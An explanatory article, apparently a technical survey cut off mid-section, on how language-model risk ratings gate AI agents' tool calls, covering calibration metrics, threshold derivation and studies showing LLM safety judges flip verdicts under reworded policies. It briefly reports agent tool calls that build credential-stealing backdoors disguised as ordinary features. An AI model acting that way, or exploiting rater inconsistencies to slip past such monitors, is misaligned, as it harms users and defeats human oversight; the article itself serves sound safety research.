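# Consistency and calibration of language-model risk ratings for proposed actions

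## What is a language-model risk rating, and where is it used?

A language-model risk rating is a language model's estimate, given as a number or a word, of how risky a proposed action is. The actions are proposed by AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer rather than only answer questions. Developers use the ratings to decide which actions an agent may take unattended and which need a person's approval. Researchers also use them to describe what large numbers of agents have already done.

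*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post by the AI company Anthropic, adapts examples from the company's internal incident log. In one, a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, often stored both as a local copy on the programmer's machine and as a remote copy on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern that matches the old ones, and prepares a command to delete them. Anthropic would block the deletion because it is irreversible, the request was vague, and the programmer may have meant only the local copies.

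Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services, or sending messages to other agents. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The model writes out the name of the tool and what it should do, in this case a deletion command with its branch names. The software around the model executes the call and returns the result, and the agent adjusts its plan and acts again. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this loop as continuing until the agent finishes the task or needs a person's input.

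A tool call exists as text before it has any effect, so other software can inspect it first. A gate inspects the call and then lets it run, blocks it, or sends it to a human. The simplest gate asks the user about every call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files. Users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic warns that after so many requests they stop paying close attention. Fixed permissions reduce the number of requests. For example, a user can let an agent read a calendar without asking each time but still require approval before it sends an invitation. But fixed permissions are coarse for a general tool such as the command line, where the same permission covers listing a repository's branches and deleting them, whereas a risk rating applies to the particular call.

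Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives the simplest form of the rule. A language model, called the rater, assigns a score *s(a)* between 0 and 100 to an action *a*. The gate runs the action if *s(a)* is below a threshold θ and otherwise sends it to a person. Suppose θ is 50. If the rater gives the branch deletion a 70, the gate asks the programmer, who can answer that only the local branches should be deleted. If the rater gives it a 30, the deletion runs without review and removes the remote branches too.

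The gate makes an error when it lets a dangerous action through (a miss, or false negative) or stops a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive). Turan's test set of 125 hand-labelled coding actions includes examples likely to cause each error. The command `rm -rf node_modules` looks dangerous because `rm -rf` deletes a folder and its contents without asking, but this folder holds only packages that the programmer can download again. An encoded version of `rm -rf` looks like a string of random letters but may delete a whole project. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that the gate should have blocked outright. Turan chose these figures rather than measuring them, but few people would dispute their order.

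Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Engineers usually report both errors as rates. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the gate lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the gate stops 8 of those 10 along with 20 harmless ones. The miss rate is 20% and the false-alarm rate is about 2%. But 20 of the 28 actions the human is asked about are harmless, which is how approval fatigue returns.

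All this assumes that the rating is consistent, meaning that it stays the same when only irrelevant features of the input or the run change. What counts as irrelevant depends on the case. If the programmer had named the remote branches and asked for their deletion, the same command would be harmless, and the rating should fall. If the programmer had written "tidy up" instead of "clean up", or the branch names had come in another order, the danger would be unchanged. If the rating still moved from 45 to 55, a gate with a threshold of 50 would allow the deletion for one version of the input and block it for the other.

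### Self-rating and separate raters

In OpenHands, an open-source framework for building software agents, the acting agent can rate the risk of its own actions. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a component that adds a `security_risk` field to each tool call, with the values `low`, `medium`, `high` and `unknown`. A confirmation policy then compares the rating with a threshold, `high` by default, to decide whether the user must approve the action. The agent waits for the user's decision and may try something safer if the user refuses. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that OpenHands still used the self-rating and that the agent's prompt told it to fill in the field. By then, OpenHands could also combine the self-rating with ratings from an external security service and two sets of fixed rules. It uses the most severe rating,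 and counts an analyzer that fails as `high`.

Self-rating takes little extra compute, because the agent produces the rating with the call and no second model is needed. The agent also has the whole conversation to draw on. But an agent that has misread the request will probably repeat the mistake in its rating. In the branch case, the agent prepared the deletion because it took "old branches" to include the remote ones, and on that reading the deletion is exactly what the user asked for.

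A separate rater does not have that commitment, but it has only the information in its prompt. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the tool calls of agents that run on other models. The prompt contains the tool's name, a shortened version of its arguments, and features extracted by fixed rules, such as whether the action is irreversible. The paper's main text also lists workflow context among the inputs, but the printed template has no slot for the user's words. Without them, a rater can recognise a deletion but cannot tell whether anybody wanted it. The template can also include a risk level suggested by the fixed rules, in which case the rating is not entirely the model's own.

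Commercial coding agents also use separate raters. In Claude Code's auto mode, a rater takes the user's place in approving actions. OpenAI says the reviewer in Codex is another Codex agent with a narrower job.

### Numbers, words and verdicts

Turan's rater returns an integer from 0 to 100, but only for actions that fixed rules cannot settle. The first Codex reviewer also used a numeric score, and the code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)* let it approve an action only if `risk_score` was below 80.

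Pan and colleagues ask the model for a risk score between 0 and 1, divided into low (0 to 0.3), medium (0.3 to 0.6), high (0.6 to 0.85) and critical (0.85 to 1). The bands differ in width and share end points, so a score of exactly 0.6 is both medium and high. More importantly, the score is not a probability, although it looks like one. The prompt describes the bands by the size of the possible impact, from minimal to severe, and never mentions how likely the harm is, so a 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that something goes wrong. The system combines the score with a penalty set by fixed rules and subtracts the result from a budget shared by all the steps of a task, instead of checking each score against its own threshold. A risky early step therefore leaves less room for later ones.

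*AgentTrust* (2026), a system that intercepts agents' tool calls, prompts a model to rate an action's overall risk from none to critical. The model also gives a level for each of four kinds of risk (data exposure, system impact, credentials, and going beyond the task) and a word for how hard the action would be to reverse. It adds a verdict of allow, warn, block or review, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a sentence or two of reasoning. A confidence of 0.95 beside the word "low" presumably means that the rater is nearly sure the action is safe, whereas a score of 0.95 from the rater of Pan and colleagues means that the action is critical. The prompt doesn't specify which level calls for which verdict, so the model decides case by case whether "high" means block or review.

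The simplest format is a verdict alone. For example, the fast first stage of auto mode answers only yes (block) or no (allow). Engineers have no number to compare with a threshold, and the cut-off is implicit in the model's judgement. To move it, they change the instructions, as Anthropic did when it told that stage to err on the side of blocking.

### A million tool calls, rated from 1 to 10

Ratings can also be used to study agents' actions rather than to gate them. In the February 2026 study cited earlier for its definition of an agent, Anthropic had its language model Claude rate 998,481 tool calls to find out how risky agents' work is in practice. The calls were a random sample from late 2025 and early 2026, taken from the company's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Claude was therefore rating actions by Claude models, though in a separate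 pass rather than at the moment of acting.

The unit was the single call, because Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into one session. Claude judged each call in its surrounding context, but the study could not follow how calls add up to a longer course of action. On the risk scale, 1 stood for actions with no consequences if something goes wrong and 10 for actions that could cause substantial harm. A second score from 1 to 10 measured autonomy, from following explicit human instructions to operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters, left out clusters with too few calls or customers, and averaged the scores within each. These are the clusters it published as examples of high risk or high autonomy:

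| What the calls in the cluster do | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Build backdoors that steal API keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Move metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieve and display patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Respond to fire emergencies and give fire safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Deploy bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
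| Escalate privileges and steal credentials in security tests, disguised as development | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Send meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Watch email and alert staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Run routine checks of system health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Even among these extremes, no cluster averaged above 6.0, and the vast majority of actions were rated at the low end of the scale. Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. It found at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, in around 80% of the calls, and some human involvement in 73%.

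Anthropic described the two ends of the risk scale but deliberately set no rigid criteria for the levels, relying on Claude's general judgement of the context. This lets Claude consider factors that a rubric might have missed. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, the scores are more useful for comparing actions than for reading any single score in absolute terms, and calls them "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements". The full prompts are in a separate appendix.

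Most of the scores in the table look sensible relative to each other. Handling sodium scores higher than showing a medical record, and both score far higher than a meeting reminder. But stealing credentials (3.3) scores slightly lower than deploying bug fixes (3.6), which seems odd. Perhaps Claude correctly gave the thefts a lower score because it recognised them as authorised security tests, or perhaps they were real thefts and the disguise worked. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because there are no written criteria for a 3 or a 4.

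The averages also don't show whether any single call scored high, and those are the calls a gate exists to catch. A mean of 3.6 could come from calls that all score 3 or 4, or from nine calls at 3 and one at 9.

Anthropic was also limited in how far it could validate Claude's classifications. It checked them against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying customer data. Anthropic reports that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but sometimes identified a human who was not there, so the true share of calls with human involvement is probably below 73%. It does not report whether the risk scores tend to be too high or too low. It could hardly have compared them with the harm that followed, because it often cannot tell whether an action was real. It believes that many of the attempts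 to steal data were evaluations staged to test a model, and it cannot tell whether the trades went through. A backdoor in a test environment may hurt no one and still deserve its score of 6.0 because of what it would do elsewhere.

Errors in single scores are tolerable in a survey of a million calls, because they partly cancel out in an average, and a rater that is consistently too lenient still puts the clusters in roughly the right order. A gate compares one action's rating with a threshold, so it has no other ratings to average out an error. The meaning of a score also varies between systems. A score six-tenths of the way up the scale is the highest cluster mean in Anthropic's table and the border of "high" for Pan and colleagues, while the first Codex reviewer would have allowed an action rated 60. Anyone using such a score to decide whether to allow the deletion of the remote branches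 first needs to know whether the deletion would get the same rating if the programmer had worded the request a little differently or if the rater ran again. They also need to know what share of the actions with that rating go on to do harm.

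## What must be true of a rating before a threshold on it makes sense?

Suppose a rater gives the branch deletion a 70 out of 100. The number could be an estimate of how likely the deletion is to do harm, how much harm it could do, or both combined. It could also reflect that the programmer never clearly authorised the deletion. These meanings can lead to different ratings. A deletion that goes against the programmer's wishes may do almost no damage if a colleague keeps full copies of every branch, while one the programmer asked for does a lot of damage if a branch held the only copy of a month's work.

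A probability only makes sense for a particular event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that a single interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, but the chance that at least one interaction does so over a year can be much higher. Similarly, if each of an agent's actions has an independent 0.1% chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one of 1,000 actions does is about 63%. A gate decides on one action at a time, so the rating should be the probability that this one action does harm. The rating also requires a definition of harm. "A colleague loses work" and "the programmer objects" are different events, and a rating could match the frequency of one and be far off for the other.

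Like the impact scale of Pan and colleagues, many prompts cover the size of the harm but not its likelihood. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) has a similar scale for whole tools, which language models rate from their names and descriptions. Level 1 is for read-only tools, level 4 for irreversible actions or system-level permissions, and level 5 for large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy. A tool that permanently deletes branches would presumably get a 4 whether or not anyone still needs the branches.

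### Merging probability and size

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is expected loss, which multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. An action with a 50% chance of losing 10 hours of work has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5 hours, and one with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 hours has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 hours. A certain loss of 10 hours also has an expected loss of 10 hours, so someone who sees only that number can't tell it from the 1% chance of losing 1,000. The difference affects what to do next, because a likely loss of 10 hours is a reason to check whether the branches are still in use, while a remote chance of losing 1,000 is a reason to make a backup.

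Expected loss also has what Gasiola and colleagues call a blind spot, since an extreme harm can come out as a minimal risk if it is improbable enough. Pan and colleagues raise the same concern about agents, because most runs cause almost no loss and a few cause a great deal. An older definition, which TU Delft's online engineering textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* credits to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), avoids this problem because it doesn't multiply probability by consequence. It treats risk as a set of scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence. A rater that reports the two separately lets the operator either multiply them or first set a hard limit on the size of the consequence and then consider probability.

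Some rubrics merge permission into the score as well. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) includes one for a language model that grades the tool calls in an agent's log. The scale goes from 3, for no risk, down to 0, and every level below 3 describes calls that the agent made without asking the user for permission or confirmation. Read literally, none of those levels covers a dangerous transfer that the user had confirmed. "Likely Mild Risk" and "Possible Severe Risk" also share a score of 1, so an appointment that the agent probably booked wrongly and a large transfer that may have gone to the wrong account can get the same grade. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) still uses the same five labels and four scores. This scale may be good enough for grading finished runs, but a gate that received only the score could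 not treat the appointment and the transfer differently.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Now let the rating be a probability *p* that the action is harmful, under a fixed definition of harm. If the gate runs the action, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. If the gate stops it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_alarm, where C_alarm is the cost of a false alarm. Stopping is the better choice, or at least as good, when

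*p* × C_miss ≥ (1 − *p*) × C_alarm

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_alarm / (C_miss + C_alarm).

The right-hand side is the threshold. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard rule to language models that rate how likely a software patch is to fail its tests. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091, and the gate should stop an action even when it is 90% likely to be harmless. Turan's penalties from the previous section give thresholds of 1/6 (about 0.17) for actions that needed approval and 1/51 (about 0.02) for actions that the gate should have blocked.

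The size of a possible loss should affect the threshold, not the probability compared with it. If the programmer decides that losing a branch would be twice as bad as first thought, the threshold should fall, but the chance that somebody still needs the branch has not changed. Language models do not reliably keep the two separate. When Kudum and colleagues changed only the losses and the threshold in the prompt, the stated probabilities also changed.

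The derivation assigns no loss to correct decisions, but a gate that asks a human takes up that person's time whether or not the action turns out to be harmful. If every stop carries the same loss, the threshold becomes C_alarm / C_miss, or 0.1 instead of 0.091 in the ten-to-one case. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general rule for medical decisions, with a separate value for each of the four combinations of decision and outcome.

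A more serious simplification is the assumption that every miss does the same amount of harm. Suppose a false alarm wastes one hour in the case of either action above. The action that could destroy 10 hours of work then has a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.091, and its 50% chance of harm is far above that. The action that could destroy 1,000 hours has a threshold of 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Its 1% chance of harm is about ten times the threshold, so the gate should stop this action too, but a gate that used 0.091 for every action would let it run. A fixed threshold on probability is therefore sound only where the possible harms are roughly similar in size. Otherwise, the gate also needs an estimate of the size of each action's possible harm so that it can compute a threshold for that action.

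### Discrimination and calibration

The formula assumes that ratings are calibrated, meaning that about 9.1% of the actions rated 0.091 turn out to be harmful. A rater can be calibrated without being good at discrimination, which is ranking harmful actions above harmless ones, and vice versa.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so halving every rating leaves it unchanged.

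Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, where models estimated facts such as the incomes of census respondents, state calibration as a condition on every value *r* that the rater uses:

P(harmful | rating = *r*) = *r*.

Calibration is relative to a particular population of actions. If 10% of the actions that a rater gives 0.10 are harmful, the rating is calibrated for that population. At a company where only 1% of such actions are harmful, the same rating is ten times too high.

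Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a rater is from this condition. An evaluator sorts *n* rated actions into bins by rating, often ten bins of equal width. If bin *k* holds *n*ₖ actions with a mean rating of *s*ₖ, and a share *o*ₖ of them turn out harmful, then

ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |*o*ₖ − *s*ₖ|.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each rating *s*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one:

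Brier = (1 / *n*) × Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Lower is better for both. The Brier score also splits into parts. Let each group *k* contain the actions that share one exact rating, and let *b* be the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. Then

Brier = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*)(*s*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*)(*o*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The first sum is the calibration error. The sum after the minus sign is the resolution, which is large when the rater sorts actions into groups with very different rates of harm. The last term depends only on the base rate, so no rater can change it.

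Suppose two raters score the same 1,000 actions, 100 of which are harmful. Rater A gives every action a 0.10. Rater B gives each harmful action a 0.30 and each harmless one a 0.20.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Calibration error within the Brier score | 0 | 0.085 |
| Resolution within the Brier score | 0 | 0.090 |
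| Errors at a threshold of 0.5 | 100 misses | 100 misses |
| Errors at a threshold of 0.25 | 100 misses | none |
| Errors at a threshold of 0.091 | 900 false alarms | 900 false alarms |

Rater A rates every action 0.10, and 10% of the actions are harmful, so it is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless, because a gate that relies on it must run everything or stop everything. Rater B rates every harmful action 0.30 and every harmless one 0.20, so a gate with a threshold of 0.25 makes no mistakes. But an operator who treats a missed harmful action as ten times as bad as a false alarm would set the threshold at 0.091. All of Rater B's ratings are above that, so the gate would raise 900 false alarms. Rater B's Brier score consists entirely of calibration error, which a correction fitted on labelled cases could remove by mapping 0.30 to 1 and 0.20 to 0. No such correction can help Rater A, because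 it gives every action the same rating.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) reports a real case much like Rater B, although the model rated prompts instead of agent actions. Qwen3Guard, a small language model trained to detect unsafe text, scored a test set in which half the prompts were injections, text written to hijack a model's instructions. Its AUROC was 0.968 and its ECE 0.474. Messoudi and Mansar wanted attacks to make up at most 15% of the prompts that the gate let through. A threshold of 0.15 would have met that target if the scores had been calibrated. With that threshold, the gate let through nearly every harmless prompt, but 47.8% of everything it let through was an attack. Unlike Rater B's scores, which are too high for a threshold of 0.091, Qwen3Guard's were too low for its threshold. With a threshold chosen on labelled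 prompts, attacks fell to 13.5% of what the gate let through, and 93.1% of the harmless prompts still got through.

Messoudi and Mansar show that perfect calibration ensures that the harmful share of the actions that run does not exceed the threshold. However, it does not limit the miss rate. With Rater A and a threshold of 0.25, only 10% of the actions that run are harmful, but the gate lets every harmful action run.

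### Why a good ECE can mislead

Rater A's ECE is zero because it ignores the action and always reports the base rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) and *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, both warn that any rater that does this will have a perfect ECE. A high ECE is always a bad sign, but a rater can have a low one without distinguishing risky actions from safe ones.

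Messoudi and Mansar found a similar result when models judged whether a document was relevant to a search query. Kev, a small decision model, was better calibrated as released than after further training, with an ECE of 0.051 against 0.16. But further training raised its AUROC from 0.599 to 0.81. With errors limited to 15% for both versions, their statistical procedure found an acceptable threshold only for the trained one.

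ECE can get worse when a rater improves. If Rater A instead gives the harmful actions 0.101 and the harmless ones 0.099, its ranking becomes perfect, but its ECE rises from 0 to about 0.18. This happens because the harmful actions now form their own group, which is 100% harmful but rated about 10%. The Brier score improves slightly, from 0.0900 to 0.0896. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which half the cases are positive and a tiny change in the scores raises the ECE from 0 to almost 1/2.

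These jumps matter for raters that use only a few round numbers, because their ECE depends heavily on which of those numbers share a bin. Rater B has an ECE of 0.25 with ten bins. With five bins, its ratings of 0.20 and 0.30 both fall in the bin from 0.20 to just below 0.40. The mean rating in that bin is 0.21 and the share of harmful actions is 0.10, so the ECE falls to 0.11 without any change in the ratings.

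Opposite errors can also cancel out when a rater gives many actions the same rating. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 actions are deletions, half of them harmful, and the other 800 are harmless file reads. Rater A's 0.10 is right on average, so the ECE is still zero, but the rating is five times too low for deletions and too high for file reads.

Using many distinct values causes a different problem, because few actions then share a rating. If every rating occurs only once, the observed frequency for each is either 0 or 1, and even a rater that gives the true probabilities will look badly calibrated. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) constructs a case in which a forecaster who reports the true probabilities gets a measured ECE of at least 1/3, while one who always reports 0.5 gets an ECE that approaches zero as the number of cases grows. Wider bins reduce this problem but bring back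 the averaging that made Rater B look better than it was.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends the calibration part of the Brier score as an alternative that needs no bins. It needs none when a rater uses a few fixed values, since each value forms its own group, but if ratings rarely repeat, someone still has to group them. The calibration part alone would also give Rater A a perfect score, so it needs to be read alongside the resolution or the AUROC. When harm is rare, the total Brier score can understate a large practical difference between raters. Rater B scores 0.085 and Rater A scores 0.090, even though Rater B's ratings allow a gate that makes no errors and Rater A's allow no useful gate.

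Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose cutoff calibration error, a measure closer to what a gate does. For every possible range of ratings, they add up the differences between outcome and rating for the actions in that range and divide by the total number of actions. The cutoff calibration error is the largest of these results in absolute value. For Rater B it is 0.18, from the 900 harmless actions rated 0.20. A small value guarantees that, at any threshold derived from the losses from each kind of error, no correction that preserves the order of the ratings could reduce the expected loss by much. Rater A's error is zero on this measure too, because there is nothing in its ratings to correct.

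### Requirements for each use

How much of this a rating needs depends on what the operator does with it.

| Use of the rating | Ranking | Stable scores | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare actions with each other | yes | no | no |
| Apply a threshold tuned on labelled actions | yes | yes | no |
| Apply a threshold derived from costs | yes | yes | near the threshold |
| Apply a different threshold to each action, according to its possible damage | yes | yes | near every threshold in use |

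Comparing actions is the least demanding use of a rating. An agent with three ways to clean up a repository can take the one with the lowest rating as long as the order is right, whatever the numbers mean. AUROC only partly tests that order, because it compares harmful actions only with harmless ones. It does not measure whether a rater rates deleting a database as riskier than deleting a branch when both count as harmful.

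To tune a threshold, the operator collects actions with known outcomes, tries different thresholds on them, and keeps the one with the lowest total loss. This is how someone would find 0.25 for Rater B. The ratings can be on any scale, even one unrelated to probability. But near the threshold they must reliably rank riskier actions above safer ones, and a given rating must correspond to the same level of risk in new cases as in the labelled ones.

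An operator can compute a threshold from the costs of errors instead of searching for one on labelled actions, which helps when labels are scarce or costs change often. For a calibrated score, *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that thresholding at the cost ratio is the best decision rule that uses the score alone. Flores and colleagues note that the score only has to be calibrated at the threshold, provided that harm frequencies are above the threshold for scores above it and below the threshold for scores below it. For example, if a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, the derived threshold is 1/4, and the gate makes no errors with Rater B even though both of its ratings are wrong as probabilities.

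The condition has to hold for each rating value separately, not just on average. Rater B meets it on average, since all its ratings are above 0.091 and 10% of the actions it rated are harmful, which is also above 0.091. However, none of the 900 actions it rated 0.20 are harmful, and the gate stops them all.

Checking calibration near a low threshold takes a lot of data. Among 100 actions that a perfectly calibrated rater puts at 0.09, about 9 should turn out harmful, but the count could easily be 5 or 14 by chance. With a threshold of 0.001, an operator could watch 1,000 actions rated 0.001 and see no harm. Gasiola and colleagues warn that someone who estimates probabilities purely from past frequencies will then put the risk at zero.

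A tuned threshold and a derived one both depend on stable scores. If rewording the prompt raised all of Rater B's ratings by 0.06, the ranking would still be perfect. But the harmless actions would be rated 0.26, and a gate with a threshold of 0.25 would stop all 900 of them.

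## Does rewording the action or the rules change the rating?

Most of the text a rater reads can be reworded without changing the danger. In the branch case, `git push origin --delete old-login` and `git push origin :old-login` both remove the remote branch `old-login`. The agent may also describe what it is doing, for example as "removing old branches" or "deleting branches that match the pattern". The developer's rules may say that an agent "must not" delete shared work without permission, or that it "is prohibited from" doing so. A consistent rater would give the same rating whichever wording of the action, the description or the rules it read.

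Researchers have mostly tested the effect of rewording the rules, and mostly with models rating finished texts or agent runs. Their results may not hold for actions that are still awaiting approval.

### Rewriting the rules without changing their meaning

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran the most careful of these tests. Their raters read the record of a whole agent run and a written safety policy, then labelled the run "safe" or "unsafe". The test used 300 runs from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge, two public collections with human safety labels. The policy listed six kinds of unsafe conduct, such as sharing user data without authorisation or taking a consequential step the user had not verified.

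A separate language model rewrote the policy in three ways meant to preserve its meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the original clause is "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The first kind of rewrite restructures the sentence, for instance by making private information its subject. The second substitutes synonyms, so that the agent "is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent". The third puts the exception first, stating that sharing is acceptable once someone has verified the authorisation and is otherwise a violation.

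Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the strength of the prohibition, the exceptions, and what to decide in case of doubt. A rewrite entered the main analysis only if all three agreed that all six points were unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the model redid the others until they passed. A lawyer might still object that "confidential data" and "private information" mean different things.

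Raters also change their verdicts when nothing in the prompt changes, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times, measured how often two runs disagreed, and subtracted this jitter:

excess flips = share of verdicts that change under a rewrite − jitter.

The table gives results in percent. A negative number means that rewriting the policy changed fewer verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. The last column is for a different test, in which the policy actually became more lenient, and its figures include jitter (verdict changes from rerunning the same prompt).

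| Rater | Jitter | Restructured sentences | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | All three rewrites | Strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

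The first four are small, cheap models of the kind that developers use for automated checks, and GPT-5.6-sol is the flagship of its family. The paper's headline result is that equivalent rewrites flip up to 9.1% of verdicts above jitter, which is DeepSeek's figure for moved exceptions. Gemini's figure for restructured sentences is higher, at 10.4%, but Gemini often returned answers that the software could not read, and the table leaves those out. A gate would still have to handle them, and if every unreadable answer to a rewritten policy counts as a flip, Gemini's overall figure rises from 7.6% to 26.6%.

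In one run, an agent republished public-health material in a blog post. Human annotators labeled this safe under both a strict and a lenient standard, and DeepSeek rated it safe all three times under the original policy. When synonyms replaced some of the policy's words, DeepSeek rated the same run unsafe because the agent had not checked whether it could use copyrighted content. It did the same when the policy's exception came first. In another run, an agent tried to collect a competitor's prices, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its rating from unsafe to safe when "is prohibited from" replaced "must not".

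When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes that had no bearing on the policy's rules, between 2.5% and 10.5% of the small raters' verdicts changed. These figures include jitter. Of the 43 changes, 35 went from safe to unsafe, perhaps because the official-looking notes made the policy seem stricter.

A study that records only verdicts misses rating changes that don't cross the threshold. For example, if a rewrite moved a rating from 20 to 40, a gate with a threshold of 50 would still let the action run. The excess flips are therefore weak evidence of how far a 0-to-100 score would move.

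### Why a rater must also respond to real changes

A rater can pass this first test by ignoring the policy, for example by calling every run unsafe, so Weng and colleagues added a second test. It uses a strict and a lenient policy that cover the same six kinds of conduct. Under the strict policy, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorised that recipient, and doubtful cases count as unsafe. Under the lenient one, sharing is unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient or that the sharing does significant harm, and doubtful cases lean towards safe. When the lenient policy replaces the strict one, a good rater should change many verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

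All five raters passed. The small raters changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, and GPT-5.6-sol changed 59%. Only one of the 516 changes was from safe to unsafe.

Weng and colleagues conclude that raters respond about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones and cannot tell them apart. That seems too strong. Even for Gemini, switching to a lenient policy changed more than four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, and for DeepSeek it changed about 20 times as many. A smaller change in meaning supports their conclusion better. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" produced 4.9% excess flips for Claude Haiku 4.5 and none for DeepSeek, while moving an unchanged exception produced more for both models.

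A rater can also give stable ratings because it never applies the rule being reworded. In *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use risky third-party add-ons, the prompt included a rule to count attempts at forbidden actions as dangerous, but Claude Haiku 4.5 often treated failed attempts as harmless. It might do so however the rule is worded.

### Flips on clear cases

Some instability is forgivable when the case is ambiguous. ASSEBench has a strict and a lenient human label for each run, so Weng and colleagues called a run clear if the two labels agreed and ambiguous if they differed. They counted a flip as unreasonable if an equivalent rewrite caused it on a clear run. Among the small raters, 18% to 43% of all flips were unreasonable. Some rewrites moved exceptions, which may change the emphasis. Without those rewrites, the range was 15% to 34%. The share was 31% for GPT-5.6-sol,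 even though it had no excess flips.

These shares look worse than they are because Weng and colleagues did not subtract jitter from them. Three of the five kinds of rewrite in the analysis were equivalent, and for most raters about two-thirds of the labelled runs were clear cases, so about 40% of random flips would be unreasonable (3/5 × 2/3). GPT-5.6-sol's share was lower, at 31%, and it flipped no more often under rewrites than in repeated runs, so most of its unreasonable flips are probably jitter on clear cases. This jitter is still a problem for a gate, but better wording would not fix it.

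The paper's summary score has the same weakness. GPT-5.4-mini (0.70) scores higher than GPT-5.6-sol (0.54) mainly because it has a lower share of unreasonable flips, but only half of GPT-5.4-mini's labelled runs were clear, so it had fewer opportunities for such flips.

The excess flip rate on clear runs alone is better evidence because it subtracts jitter. It is 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, and all four rates are statistically significant. So small raters sometimes change their verdict on a clear case because the policy is worded differently, but only in a few cases per hundred.

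### Wording that makes a rater stricter overall

Flips in both directions partly cancel out. A wording that pushes most verdicts the same way is worse for a gate because it has the same effect as moving the threshold.

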